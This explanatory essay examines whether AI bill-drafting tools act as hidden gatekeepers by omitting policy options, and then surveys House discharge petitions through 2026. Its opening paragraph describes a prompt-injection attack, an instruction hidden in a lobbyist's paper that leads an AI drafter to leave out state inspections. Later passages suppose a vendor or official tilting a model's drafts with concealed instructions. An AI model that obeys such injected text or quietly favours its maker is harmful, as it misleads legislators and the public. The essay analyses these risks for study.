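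Someone else can also cause an omission on purpose through a prompt-injection attack, which hides instructions for an AI system in text that it will read. For instance, an association of dam owners could send the aide a long policy paper containing a hidden instruction to leave out state inspections. If the aide uploads the paper and asks for a bill, the AI system might follow the instruction. Gudiño-Rosero simulated attacks of this kind on AI systems that write consensus statements, using opinions from a 2023 experiment in the United Kingdom. The attacks' success depended on the attacker's rhetoric and on how evenly opinion was divided. The simulations involved statements of opinion, so the risk to bills is an inference.

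### Political slant

A chatbot's political leanings might also lead it to favor some options, though much of the evidence on this comes from ordinary writing. *IssueBench* (2025) tests whether models lean toward one side when people ask for help with essays, articles and similar texts. It takes 212 political issues from real conversations with chatbots, frames each in three ways, and combines them with 3,916 kinds of writing request to make 2,490,576 prompts. The models leaned in similar directions on many issues. On a subset of 20, all the models were closer to the views of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters.

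*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people wrote with AI systems that favored one side of an issue. Both their writing and their later attitudes moved toward that side, often without their noticing. Less is known about how this happens when the AI introduces an idea that is new to the writer. That case is more relevant to an aide who has not yet settled on a policy.

Lucau and Voicu also cite experiments by Chen and colleagues with more than 19,000 participants. All seven AI models tested were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements and were better at moving people toward Democratic positions. The participants were ordinary people rather than legislative staff, who know more about the issues and work for someone with firm opinions.

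None of these experiments involved drafting a bill. A conservative office that asks for a conservative bill will presumably notice if it gets a liberal one, so slant is more likely to matter where an option has no obvious party label. For example, a model that leans toward government programs might suggest state inspectors more often, and private inspectors might come up more often with a model that leans toward business.

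Lucau and Voicu argue that legislators should worry less about stable political bias in AI models than about the models' ignorance of the local situation, and their results do show such ignorance. But they gave each model a finished proposal and asked it for the reasons, so we can learn little from the study about which policies the models would have suggested.

An AI company has a financial interest in bills about AI, such as one that would make it pay for harm its products cause to children. Priestley worries that a company could adjust its model to favor its own interests when legislators ask for help. When she asked chatbots about the dangers of AI, though, she was surprised to get evidence that it was risky. That is reassuring about how chatbots answer open-ended questions, but a company could influence a bill less conspicuously by having its model define "harm" narrowly.

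### Defaults that nobody revisits

The aide asks for a bill to help owners pay for dam inspections, which cost $10,000 each. The chatbot writes in a tax credit, though a grant would cover the cost for any owner. The credit works as well as a grant for an owner who owes at least $10,000 in tax, but may be worth nothing to one who owes none. A $10,000 deduction would save a company taxed at 21 percent only $2,100. An aide who thinks of all three as "help with costs" might not realize there was a choice. The credit would also give the Ways and Means Committee a chance to block the bill.

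Human drafters also make choices like this, but they tend to ask first. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes how Ward Hussey, for many years the main drafter of federal tax law, worked after the Second World War. Members of Congress might first agree on a policy in plain terms. Hussey would then question the staff closely about its consequences and other ways to achieve it. He and a colleague wrote the text only after that.

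Congress moved away from this method long before chatbots. In the mid-1990s the Ways and Means Committee began requiring legislative language before its members met to work on a bill, and outside groups supplied more of the text. AI takes the change further, since a finished bill can now appear before anyone has discussed the policy. TaxProf Blog also suggests that staff could use AI to bring back some of the old discussion. An aide could tell the chatbot to ask questions, as Hussey did, before it writes anything.

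Whether aides do this will depend on how much they know and how much time they have. According to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, congressional staff who draft with AI don't have to learn the issue as deeply and are less familiar with what their bills do. The article relies on accounts from people in and around Congress, not a study comparing staff with and without AI. If these accounts are right, AI both adds unexamined choices to a bill and makes the aide less able to recognize them.

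The simplest defaults may be the most likely to stay in a bill. If a chatbot defines "State" as the 50 states, an aide from one of those states could read the definition several times without noticing a problem. A tribal government that wants the money to inspect its dams would notice immediately that the definition leaves it out, but it might not see the bill until much later.

### Copies of existing law

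Suppose nearly every existing dam law relies on either owners or state employees to inspect dams. The representative would also have liked to consider having insurers do it, because they will have to pay if a dam fails. If few or no statutes work this way, a chatbot has little to imitate and is unlikely to suggest it.

Calo raises this concern about legislators who want to depart from past practice, since AI drafters learn from existing laws. Lucau and Voicu's Romanian results are consistent with it, because their models did much better with standard measures than with unusual ones. But those models were explaining laws that others had proposed, and a model that is bad at inferring a sponsor's unusual reasons may still be able to generate unusual policies.

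*Can AI agents make law?* (2026) tested invention more directly by having AI agents draft constitutions for a society of AI agents. The central provisions overlapped with existing human constitutions and proposals for AI rights. Some provisions had no direct counterpart in human law, but most of the new concepts recombined existing ideas. The drafts contained little about humans, and most of that came from two of the models. The study examines legal drafting, but a constitution for AI agents is very different from a bill about dams.

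Copying is often a good idea, because courts have already interpreted the words of an old statute and a legislator can see how the policy worked elsewhere. Human drafters copy all the time, as the spread of model bills shows. "I think it's safe to say there are no original ideas," Roe told Hult. Amber Hulse, a South Dakota senator and lawyer, had two days to find out how other states require people to report suicide threats. She used AI summaries to work out where to look, and her research helped a colleague amend a bill. In that case, surveying existing laws gave the legislature more options than it would otherwise have had.

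The danger is greater if legislators everywhere rely on a few models that leave out the same options. Two aides in different states could then independently produce nearly the same dam bill, and each might take the other's as a sign that the approach was normal.

IssueBench found similar political leanings across models, but when six model families drafted constitutions, each produced a distinct mix of clauses. An aide who tries a second company's model may therefore find provisions that the first one left out, but the second model probably won't correct a political slant that both share. Neither study measured how similar different models' drafts of an ordinary bill would be.

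### When AI drafts fill the queue

An AI drafter can also keep an option out of a bill that the AI did not help write. Suppose a House lawyer who handles dam safety has 100 hours and ten requests, each of which takes ten hours to draft from scratch, so the lawyer can finish them all. If four of the ten instead arrive as AI-written drafts that take 20 hours each to repair, the total rises to 140 hours, and as many as four ordinary bills have to wait.

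Individual members come last in the office's queue, so most of the waiting bills will be theirs. A representative who asked the lawyer to write a bill for state inspections could lose weeks because other offices sent in faulty AI drafts. By then the committee may have finished its work on dam safety, having considered only inspections by owners.

The representative can avoid the queue by having a chatbot write the bill and asking the office only to format it. But then the lawyer will not ask how the bill should define a dam or whether it should use a grant or a tax credit. Delay in the office therefore makes the other kinds of omission more likely.

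The evidence that AI drafts delay bills is thinner than the complaints suggest. The office has said it expects AI to add to its work, and people who know the office say it already has, but neither has published figures on how long bills wait because of AI drafts. The office was already under pressure. More than 1,387 amendments to the 2025 defense bill went to the Rules Committee, according to Burke, and the House agreed to 338. In 2025 Burke hoped to fill the office's most urgent vacancies and then set up a team of two or three lawyers who could move each week to the subject with the worst backlog.

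A group of the office's staff is testing Copilot for tasks such as legal research. If it works, AI may eventually save the lawyers time as well, which they could spend on the conversations where missing options tend to come up.

Some AI-written text may never reach the lawyers. Priestley told McQue that policy staff in Vermont worry about lobbyists who draft amendments with AI and take them straight to a committee chair. If the chair accepts the text, it could become law without any lawyer reading it. Priestley didn't know of any case where this had happened.

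## Is an AI drafter a gatekeeper?

The House may never vote on state inspectors because a committee chair ignored the bill that proposed them, or because a chatbot didn't mention them to the aide who wrote the bill. If these cases are enough alike, the checks that legislatures place on chairs might also suit AI drafters. The argument from precedent has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A gatekeeper can keep an option from coming to a vote.
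2. An AI drafter affects which options people write into bills, and so which ones can come to a vote.
3. Going around the AI drafter is costly.
4. Its selection of options differs from the one the legislature would make.
5. The loss is hard to see.
6. Legislatures should therefore apply to AI drafters the kinds of checks they built for gatekeepers.

Research on committees and parties supports the first premise, although scholars disagree about how much gatekeepers use this power. The other premises depend on how a legislature uses AI. Members might choose freely among chatbots, or the legislature might buy one system for everybody. It might also use a system to screen drafts for admissibility (whether the rules allow the legislature to consider them).

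### A chatbot has no right to block

Gatekeeping is power at a stage that a proposal must pass through. The objection to calling an AI drafter a gatekeeper is that, when members choose their own chatbots, no bill has to pass through one. A representative who dislikes a chatbot's draft can ask again, use another model, call a lawyer or write the bill by hand.

Omitting a provision also has a different effect from gatekeeping. A chair who ignores the dam bill protects the status quo of two inspections. A chatbot that leaves out state inspectors still produces a bill to change the law, but with a different policy. The chatbot's influence is closer to a weak form of proposal power, like that of the House's drafting lawyers, since members can reject or rewrite the text.

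Law professor Ryan Calo told McQue that senior staff vet a first draft and members eventually read it. Several experts in the same article said this process leaves plenty of chances to edit. Calo also said that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation, and that AI might do better than some of them.

But people who edit a draft mostly work on what it contains. A senior staffer who reads the dam bill may well correct a bad definition, but will add state inspectors only if they think of it themselves. Several rounds of editing are therefore more likely to fix bad provisions than to add missing ones.

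### How hard is it to get a second opinion?

Bypassing a committee with a discharge petition takes 218 signatures, but an office can get a draft from a second chatbot in a few minutes. If we count only time and effort, the premise that an AI drafter is hard to bypass is false for most offices.

The aide has to think of looking for another draft. A sponsor knows when a bill is stuck in committee, but an aide with a polished draft and a markup the next morning has little reason to look for an alternative. Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science, told McQue that policymakers may be "seduced" by how fast and fluent the tools are, and that language models tend not to show enough uncertainty. In Stokel-Walker's *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026), Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, a British research organization, says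 officials already recognize the risk of AI output becoming a default crutch. These are experts' judgments, not measurements of how often aides stop at the first draft.

A second model also helps only if it has different gaps from the first. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that three offices each write a dam bill with a different model, and that each model omits 30 percent of the options its users would have wanted to consider. The House needs only one office to come across the option of using state inspectors, because that office can then propose it to the others.

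| How the three models' gaps are related | Chance that all three omit a given option |
|---|---|
| Independent | 2.7% |
| Half of each model's gaps shared by all three | About 15.5% |
| Identical | 30% |

If the gaps are independent, the chance that all three models omit an option is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. If the models always omit the same things, three are no better than one. In the middle row, 15 percent of options fall into a gap that all three models share, and the three rarely omit any of the rest together. Adding more models of the same sort would barely help, since they would all still miss the shared 15 percent.

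No one has measured where real models fall in this table when they draft ordinary bills. The evidence described earlier on AI-written constitutions and political slant suggests that the models' gaps only partly overlap. *Can AI agents make law?* recommends combining models so that one makes up for what another misses, although this requires more data and computation.

Members who can choose their own models may still choose the same one. When the news service MLex interviewed lawmakers about AI in the GPT-4 era, all of them used ChatGPT. The market is more varied now, and some of the South Dakota legislators described earlier use Grok.

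### Does it matter that the system has no aims?

A committee chair usually blocks a bill because the chair dislikes what the House would do with it, whereas an AI drafter may have no opinion about the policy. But the argument from precedent requires only that the drafter leave out options the legislature would have chosen, even if it has no aims. In the committee model, a committee that agrees with the median legislator never blocks anything a majority wants. An AI drafter that left out only options with no chance of passing would be equally harmless.

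There is little reason to expect such a good match. The model omits options because they are rare in its training data, because of how the aide worded the request, or because it got the law wrong. These causes have little to do with what a particular legislature wants.

But these causes may not favor anyone either. Suppose a model omits three of every ten good options at random. The legislature will pass worse laws, but no party or industry will gain on average. The usual remedy for this quality problem is a better tool. A chair's blocking, by contrast, pulls the law toward what the chair wants. The comparison with gatekeepers is stronger when an AI drafter's omissions consistently favor one side, or when someone can choose what it omits.

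Nay (2023) warned in *Large Language Models as Lobbyists* that AI systems could influence law through lobbying even without power-seeking goals. The philosopher Seth Lazar goes further in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), a lecture on AI systems that stand between people. He argues that some of these systems exercise power themselves, although this doesn't make them morally responsible for what they do. They are also always tools that some people use to exercise power over others.

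That last point answers the objection about aims, because the people who train or configure a system have aims even if the system doesn't. An AI company could tilt its model's drafts toward its own interests, as Priestley fears. Someone in a legislature could add a standing instruction to avoid proposals that raise spending, and state inspectors might then disappear from every draft. The evidence so far shows that this is possible, but not that anyone has done it.

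### Decisions that never come up

The premise that the loss is hard to see has a long history in political science. In the early 1960s, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that their colleagues looked for power only where people made decisions, and so missed the power to keep issues from being raised. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they call this "nondecision-making", which happens when a community's dominant values, accepted rules or existing power relations keep a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision.

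They take an example from a study of a small town, which the researchers called Springdale. The school administrators there had serious complaints, but they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled every question by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. So they kept quiet, and nobody had to turn them down.

Bachrach and Baratz distinguish this from deciding not to act. A chair who reads the dam bill and sets it aside has made a decision, even if the chair tells no one. A missing option in an AI draft is more like Springdale, but it is harder to discover because the aide doesn't know that an option is missing, whereas the administrators could tell a researcher what they had held back.

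Bachrach and Baratz argue that a researcher can observe a hidden issue and the bias that keeps it hidden, in reply to the objection that nobody can observe something that didn't happen. In the dam example, a researcher might find that state engineers have asked for the inspection work for years, and that no bill has ever mentioned it.

When Wolfinger (1971) wrote *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, nobody had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions, not even the scholars who introduced the idea. Wolfinger argued that the necessary data were difficult or impossible to get, and that even the available data couldn't support sensible conclusions. Similar doubts apply to AI drafters. It's easy to name a policy that a draft omits, but much harder to show that the aide would have wanted to consider it or that a majority would have voted for it.

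Researchers do have one advantage with AI that they lacked with small towns, because they can repeat the test. They can ask the same model for a dam bill 1,000 times, count how often state inspectors appear, and then change the wording of the request to see what difference it makes. They can't do this with a committee chair. Such a test would measure how often the option drops out, but not what the legislature would have done with it, and the results would soon be out of date because companies replace their models often. The loss is therefore easier to see for a researcher with access to the model than for a single office, which would find it hard to detect.

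Debnam (1975) argues in *Nondecisions and Power* that the idea of a nondecision fails to separate covert control from a general bias in the system, a criticism that matters more for AI. An AI could produce the same draft whether it had a hidden instruction to avoid state inspectors or training data that rarely mentioned them. Only the hidden instruction resembles a chair's intent to stop something, and readers can't tell from the bill's text which was the cause.

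Bachrach and Baratz's definition of power is a poor reason to treat chatbots differently from committee chairs. The definition seems to exclude chatbots because it requires a conflict of values and a threat of some penalty, and a chatbot threatens no one. But a chair can also block a bill without threatening anyone. Bachrach and Baratz's term "false" authority fits some omissions well. It applies when someone goes along with a statement in the mistaken belief that good reasons could be given for it, as when an aide drops state inspectors from a bill because a chatbot wrongly calls them unconstitutional.

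### Could AI add more options than it removes?

AI drafters often suggest new ideas, whereas a committee chair who refuses to schedule a bill doesn't put any in front of members. This may be the best reason to reject the comparison between them.

Whether an AI drafter narrows a member's options depends on what the member would have used instead. The essay *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea* observes that lawmakers are turning to AI for help they have traditionally gotten from staffers, interns or lobbyists. Suppose there are ten reasonable ways to get dams inspected. A lobbyist's model bill contains one, and a chatbot lists six when asked. The chatbot has omitted four, but a legislator without staff is still much better off than with the lobbyist's bill alone.

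Some scholars think legislatures have a duty to use AI. Bar-Siman-Tov (2025), in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an article by Michał Araszkiewicz and Monika Florczak-Wątor that calls AI in drafting "a constitutional imperative". They argue that it can help legislators overcome their individual and institutional limits, mainly by finding relevant information and catching errors. Stokel-Walker reports that a member of the public in Estonia built an AI tool that flagged mistakes in a gambling law that were costing the government about €2 million a month in tax.

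Some evidence also suggests that AI can recover neglected options. Koshy and Mordue (2025), in *Strengthening democracy*, gave GPT-4o-mini the transcripts of the Canadian Parliament's third-reading debates on three bills about carbon emissions, forced labor and online news. They asked it for three conservative and three liberal policies based on each debate, and compared the results with the bills. The model identified arguments and alternatives that the final laws often lacked.

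This is encouraging, but the researchers also checked that they could trace each policy to something a member of Parliament had said, so the model was finding options that people had already raised. An aide who asks for a first draft usually has no debate to give the chatbot, and the options most at risk of being left out are those that nobody in the office has mentioned.

Other writers expect AI to help legislatures as institutions. *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, argues that AI will let American legislators write more detailed laws, which leave the executive branch less room to make policy. *Artificial Intelligence and Parliamentary Democracy* (Conzutti, 2026) also examines how AI could strengthen parliaments against the executive. AI could have this effect even if AI drafters narrow the choices within a legislature, because a member's imperfect draft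 may still be an alternative to the government's.

More drafts don't mean more votes, however. The House has passed roughly one in fifteen of its members' bills in the current Congress. If AI doubled the number of bills and the House still passed as many as before, the share would fall to one in thirty. Committee chairs and party leaders would choose from a longer list, so AI drafters could make the existing gatekeepers more important.

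The Washington Examiner's 2026 opinion piece *Every bill will be an AI bill. Why isn’t America fluent?* argues that AI has removed the bottleneck in drafting and warns that power is shifting to corporations and the largest firms. It cites the tens of thousands of bills that American legislators filed from January through April, but that count alone doesn't show how many AI helped write.

### One system for the whole legislature

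The comparison with gatekeepers is stronger if a legislature buys a single AI drafter for all its members. Every office then has the same gaps, as in the bottom row of the table. Members also lose the differences between drafts that may lead somebody to ask why one uses owners and another uses state inspectors. If every draft uses owners, the choice looks settled.

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that software in general centralizes power as more people rely on it. A company that supplies a whole legislature can change hundreds of members' drafts with one update. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist, told Stokel-Walker that outages, sudden changes to models and pressure from vendors could alter decisions if AI becomes central to the democratic process. Fourie and colleagues add that policymakers may come to depend on such tools without realizing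 it, because the tools are often on by default and their terms of use can change without notice.

Parliaments are moving toward official AI systems, though these aren't always the only ones staff can use. According to surveys that Bar-Siman-Tov cites, the share of parliaments using AI rose from 10 percent in 2020 to 29 percent in 2024, and 27 percent planned to use it in lawmaking. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has an integrated set of AI tools. Apolitical, a network for public servants, reports that one of them helps route the tens of thousands of requests the Chamber's drafting office receives each year. But the Chamber is also making it easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT, according to Stokel-Walker, so they can still compare the official system's answers with others.

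Italy's Chamber of Deputies has backed a set of drafting and checking tools called GENAI4LEX-B. Monica Palmirani, a professor who works on the project, told Apolitical that it uses only data from safe, parliamentary sources. This should result in fewer made-up statutes in the drafts, but it might also make unusual policies rarer, since a policy that no parliamentary document discusses won't be in the data. The tools are still prototypes, and nobody has measured their effect on legislation.

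How much power a single system gives its owners depends on whether members may use other systems. If security rules ban other chatbots, an aide can't get a second AI opinion without breaking them. A body that the majority party controls may also choose the system and its settings. An instruction against new spending would then affect the minority's drafts too, and the minority might never learn of it.

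Even so, a shared AI drafter isn't a formal gate. A member who thinks of state inspectors can type the provision in by hand, and it will go through the rest of the legislative process like any other text.

### When software decides what is in order

Legislatures don't consider every amendment that members submit. Their rules may require an amendment to be relevant to the bill, for example, and the chair or the staff decide whether it is. If an AI system makes that judgment, it can keep an amendment from reaching a vote, which is negative agenda power in the ordinary sense.

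Parliaments have reason to want this kind of help. Opponents of one bill in the Italian Senate submitted millions of amendments to delay it, and AI makes it easier to produce amendments in such numbers. Stokel-Walker reports that the Senate has used AI to group similar amendments, spot overlaps and flag possible delaying tactics. PSA Parliaments, a group of academics who study legislatures, reports that Italy's parliament has also piloted a system to check whether amendments comply with constitutional and legal limits.

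Federico Bonomi, Nicola Lupo and Giovanni Piccirilli tested ChatGPT 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to Bar-Siman-Tov, the models checked the form and substance of amendments, put them in order for voting and explained them. The scholars concluded that AI could be "a significant ally" if parliaments integrate it properly. The voting order can determine which option wins, so setting it is more than a clerical task.

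In these examples the software advises, and officials still make the rulings. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) describes a tool that scores how similar amendments are. The tool saves time in preparing speeches on why some amendments are inadmissible, and it helps officials treat similar amendments alike. The IPU warns of "a few false positives" and says people need to check the results.

Whether those checks work depends on how much time the staff have. Suppose members submit 1,000 amendments, of which 100 break the rules. The software catches 90 of these, but it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 900 valid ones, or 45. A third of the 135 flagged amendments are therefore valid. Staff who review all 135 can correct the mistakes. If they have time to review only 45 at random, they will clear about 15 of the valid amendments, and the other 30 or so will never get a vote.

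A rejected amendment is easier to notice than an omission because its sponsor knows about the rejection and can complain. That makes the screen more like a committee chair, since sponsors also know when a chair is holding up their bills. Grouping amendments is less visible. If the software treats an amendment for state inspectors as a copy of one for private inspectors with a state license, an official may rule out both for a fault that only one has.

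Some legal scholars think this stage deserves more attention than drafting does. Gangi Chiodo (2026), in *The hand on the pen*, argues that constitutional theory gives parliaments the function of scrutinizing the texts and amendments before them, and so asks how AI in the amendment phase affects their ability to do this. Citino (2026), in *Avenues et défis de l’IA dans la procédure législative*, also considers a future in which AI agents draft major parts of statutes, and calls for caution within a legal framework. Bar-Siman-Tov warns that careless use of AI in a parliament's core work could threaten its autonomy and accountability, even if legislators keep the final say.

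The argument from precedent is therefore strongest for a screen whose findings officials seldom overrule. It is weakest for a chatbot that members can ignore, which is more like a lobbyist's model bill. Even where an AI drafter has great influence, a check designed for gatekeepers may not suit it. For example, members can use a discharge petition to get a dam bill out of committee, but not to get a vote on a bill for state inspectors that nobody has written.

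## Forcing a vote on a blocked proposal

If the dam bill is stuck in committee, its sponsor can try to force a vote by asking 217 colleagues to sign a discharge petition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2026), this is generally the only way to get a vote on a measure without help from its committee, the Rules Committee or majority-party leaders. The House designed the procedure to be slow and difficult.

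### From petition to floor vote

The dam bill must first spend 30 legislative days in committee. A legislative day is usually a day on which the House meets, so this can take months. Any member can then file a petition with the Clerk of the House. Members sign it in person at the front of the chamber, and the Clerk publishes their names online. They can withdraw their names until the petition reaches 218 signatures, when the list becomes final.

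The 218 signatures are a majority of the House's 435 seats, and the number doesn't fall when seats are vacant. If five seats are empty, 216 members are enough to outvote the rest, but the petition still needs 218.

The sponsor then waits seven more legislative days. After that, any signer can announce a plan to offer the motion to discharge, and the Speaker must schedule it within two legislative days. The House debates the motion for 20 minutes and votes on it. If it passes, any signer can move to take up the bill. Members can't offer the motion in the last six days of a session, so a petition that reaches 218 signatures in mid-December may be too late.

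A petition on the bill itself has two drawbacks. The committee can defeat it by reporting the bill, which then goes onto a calendar where leaders may leave it. The House also considers a discharged bill under its standing rules, which may let opponents offer amendments. Sponsors therefore usually write their own special rule for the bill and petition to discharge that rule from the Rules Committee. The Rules Committee must have had the rule for seven legislative days, but these can overlap with the 30 required for the bill.

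If the House votes to discharge the special rule and then adopts it, members take up the bill on the rule's terms. The dam bill's sponsor could write a rule that allows only one amendment, for state inspectors. A successful petition can therefore give its supporters some proposal power as well as a way around a gatekeeper.

Supporters can even settle a bill's text late in the process. The Clerk of the House's *Discharge Petition No. 27* (2026) concerns a special rule for an old bill "to advance responsible policies", but the petition's supporters wanted a vote on records about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. They could use the old bill because it had already spent the required time in committee and a special rule can replace a bill's text. Such a rule can't allow amendments unrelated to the bill, which is presumably why sponsors choose a bill with such a vague purpose.

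### How the threshold settled at 218

The House adopted its first discharge rule in 1910, the year its members rebelled against Speaker Joseph Cannon's control of the agenda. It set the threshold at 150 signatures in 1924, raised it to 218 in 1925, cut it to 145 in 1931 and returned it to 218 in 1935, where it has stayed. Under the lower thresholds, a minority could make the House spend time on a bill, though passing it still took a majority.

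For decades the House kept the names on unsuccessful discharge petitions secret. A member could tell voters that they supported a bill, refuse to sign the petition for it, and leave no public evidence of the refusal. In 1993, Representative James Inhofe used a petition to force a vote on publishing the names, and the House agreed. Since then, voters and interest groups have been able to see whom to press for a signature, but party leaders can also see which of their members have signed.

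Few discharge petitions succeed. From 1931 to 2002, House members filed 563 petitions, and 47 of them, about 8 percent, got enough signatures, according to a Congressional Research Service count. The House voted to discharge 26 times and passed 19 of the measures. Only two became law, one of them the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which set a national minimum wage. These figures understate the influence of petitions, because leaders sometimes respond to a petition by bringing up the bill themselves.

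### Supporters who won't sign

In the earlier example, a moderate in the majority party would gain from a vote to cut the owners' share from 65 percent to 50. But leaders influence committee seats, campaign help and the fate of the member's other bills, so the member may lose more by signing than one change to dam policy is worth. The member may also hope that 218 others will sign, which would bring the same vote without the member having to defy the leaders.

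Researchers have looked for this behavior among members who cosponsor a bill but refuse to sign a petition for it. Krehbiel's *Cosponsors and Wafflers from A to Z* (1995) examined a plan for a special House session on spending cuts. A majority of the House had cosponsored the plan, but its petition fell short. Krehbiel found that members' policy views explained better than party which cosponsors refused to sign. Sarah Binder, Eric Lawrence and Forrest Maltzman reanalyzed the case in 1999 and found that party did have an effect. In 2010, Susan Miller and Marvin Overby reached a similar conclusion from a larger set of petitions, from the years when signatures were public. They found that party membership made a difference beyond members' own views.

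Cosponsoring a bill takes little effort, and some members may do it to please voters without wanting the bill to pass. A cosponsor's failure to sign the petition to force a vote therefore doesn't prove that leaders applied pressure. A difference between the parties in how often cosponsors sign is better evidence, since members of both have reason to posture. But that difference could also arise because majority members expect their leaders to offer them a compromise.

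Majority-party members have also used the petition at times. Kathryn Pearson and Eric Schickler studied petitions from 1929 to 1976. For much of that period, conservative southern Democrats held powerful committee posts and blocked civil rights bills that many northern Democrats wanted, so the northerners had good reason to sign petitions against chairs from their own party.

### When leaders act first

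A discharge petition can lead to a vote on a bill even if no one offers the motion to discharge. If a petition is close to 218 signatures, the Rules Committee can write its own special rule for the bill and bring that rule to the floor first. The petition's supporters must then either accept the leaders' terms or vote the rule down and continue with their own.

In 2018, a discharge petition to force votes on immigration stopped at 216 signatures, two short of the 218 required, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2023). The Rules Committee responded with its own rule for the bill named in the petition, and the House adopted the rule but defeated the bill. The threat of a successful petition was enough to produce a vote, but the leaders chose the terms. In 2002, by contrast, a campaign finance bill whose petition had reached 218 signatures came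 up under a similar rule from the Rules Committee and became law.

Six petitions reached 218 signatures in 2024 and 2025, but only two led the House to adopt the supporters' own special rule. In three other cases, the House passed a bill under suspension of the rules, which takes a two-thirds majority. All three became law, but neither of the bills that went through the full discharge procedure had by May 2026. This doesn't show that a bill does better when leaders give way, because a bill that two-thirds of the House supports is also more likely to appeal to the Senate and the President.

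### The petitions of 2025 and 2026

On May 20, 2026, a discharge petition reached 218 signatures for the eighth time in the Congress that began in January 2025. This was already a record for the modern procedure, according to Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker*. Two more petitions reached 218, one in September and one in November, bringing the total to at least ten. Members had filed at least 28 by then, since the Clerk of the House's *Discharge Petition No. 28* (2026), on protection for Afghans in the United States, dates from November. About a third of petitions have therefore reached 218 signatures, roughly four times the rate for 1931 to 2002.

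| Subject of the petition | Reached 218 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy voting for House members with newborn children | 2025 | The House adopted a weaker arrangement instead |
| Union rights of federal workers | 2025 | Passed the House; not law by May 2026 |
| First Epstein files bill | 2025 | Became law in November 2025 |
| Health insurance subsidies | 2025 | Passed the House; not law by May 2026 |
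| Aid to Ukraine | 2026 | Passed the House in June 2026 |
| Faster negotiation of union contracts | May 2026 | Supporters won the right to force a vote |
| Benefits for combat-injured veterans | September 2026 | Passed the House in November and went to the Senate |
| Second Epstein files bill | November 2026 | Passed both chambers in December and went to the President |

The other two petitions reached 218 signatures between January and May 2026, but neither had produced a law by May 20. Axios reported then that several bills had passed the House but were stuck in the Senate. A discharge petition gets a bill past the House's gatekeepers but has no force in the Senate.

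The veterans' bill, the Major Richard Star Act, shows how leaders can respond to a petition with a rival bill. The act would let more veterans collect both full military retirement pay and disability benefits, but it had stalled for years over how to cover its roughly $11 billion cost. Democrats filed a petition in May 2026. Weeks later, Republicans proposed a rival bill that would pay for the change by cutting benefits for tinnitus and sleep apnea, according to Roll Call's *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition* (2026). Some veterans' groups and members of both parties objected, and the rival bill stalled too.

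The petition reached 218 signatures on September 15. *House passes bill to expand benefits for combat-injured veterans* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the House approved the Star Act on November 12. The vote was 392 to 18, and the bill already had 80 Senate cosponsors (Blake, 2026, *Controversial Veterans Benefit Bill Could Be Nearing Full Passage*). But the House passed a second bill on the same benefit that week. Many veterans oppose one of the House's proposals as a threat to future veterans' compensation (News From The States, 2026, *Veterans Day US House vote on contentious bill incenses vets*).

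The second Epstein bill moved much faster. It would let state attorneys general, victims and members of Congress sue the US attorney general for unlawfully withholding records. The petition reached 218 signatures on November 11, and *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (ABC News, 2026) put the earliest likely floor action at December 2 or 3. The House passed the bill on December 1, by 419 to 4 (ABC News, 2026, *House overwhelmingly passes 2nd Epstein files transparency bill*). Leaders may have decided not to wait for the petition to force a vote. The Senate passed the bill unanimously the next day. Its coauthor Thomas Massie said it reached President Trump on December 4, and Trump didn't indicate that day whether he would sign it (Backus, 2026, *What Trump Promised on Epstein Files on Campaign*).

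These lopsided votes complicate Cox and McCubbins's account of party power, in which leaders block bills that most of their party opposes. Most Republicans voted for the Star Act and the second Epstein bill, so neither vote was a roll. Those members may have supported the bills all along, and leaders may have delayed them for other reasons, such as cost. Or many members may have preferred to avoid a vote but didn't want to oppose veterans or Epstein's victims in public. Either way, the roll rate can be low even when leaders keep bills off the floor until a petition forces them to act.

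The petitions are also weak evidence against Cox and McCubbins's assumption that overruling the gatekeepers usually takes too much effort, because only a handful of the hundreds of bills the House has passed in this Congress reached a vote because of a petition.

### What a narrow majority changes

If every member of the minority party signs a petition, the number of signatures it needs from the majority is 218 minus the size of the minority. All 214 Democrats signed the second Epstein petition, so it needed four Republicans. With a minority of 200, it would have needed 18.

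Leaders also find it harder to punish members when they need every vote on other bills. They have even less influence over members who are about to leave the House, as all four Republicans who signed the second Epstein petition were. The last two signatures came from Democrats who had not signed before the House's long election break, rather than from more Republicans.

Democrats were set to force three House floor votes in one week in June 2026, when Republicans had a very small majority (Green, 2026, *Democrats exercise a House floor power grab amid small margins*). Several Republicans had signed a Democratic petition to force a vote on Ukraine aid, and more than a dozen then voted for the aid, according to CBS News' *House approves new Ukraine aid as over a dozen Republicans defect* (2026). Evidently, some members will vote for a bill even though they won't sign a petition to bring it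 to the floor.

A small majority isn't enough by itself, however. The House was also closely divided in 2021 and 2022, and no petition reached 218 signatures. Only two did between 1995 and 2022. More members of the majority now seem willing to sign the other party's petitions, perhaps because each success makes the next signature seem less like a revolt.

Most petitions still fail, some narrowly. Manríquez (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 3 that a petition for the American Dream and Promise Act, which would protect some undocumented immigrants from deportation, had 217 signatures. After the November elections, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, was still using its campaign page *Pathway to Citizenship Now* to seek one more signature. Another petition stopped at 212 signatures in July, all from Democrats, according to the Clerk of the House's *Discharge Petition No. 24* (2026).

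### How leaders stop the clock

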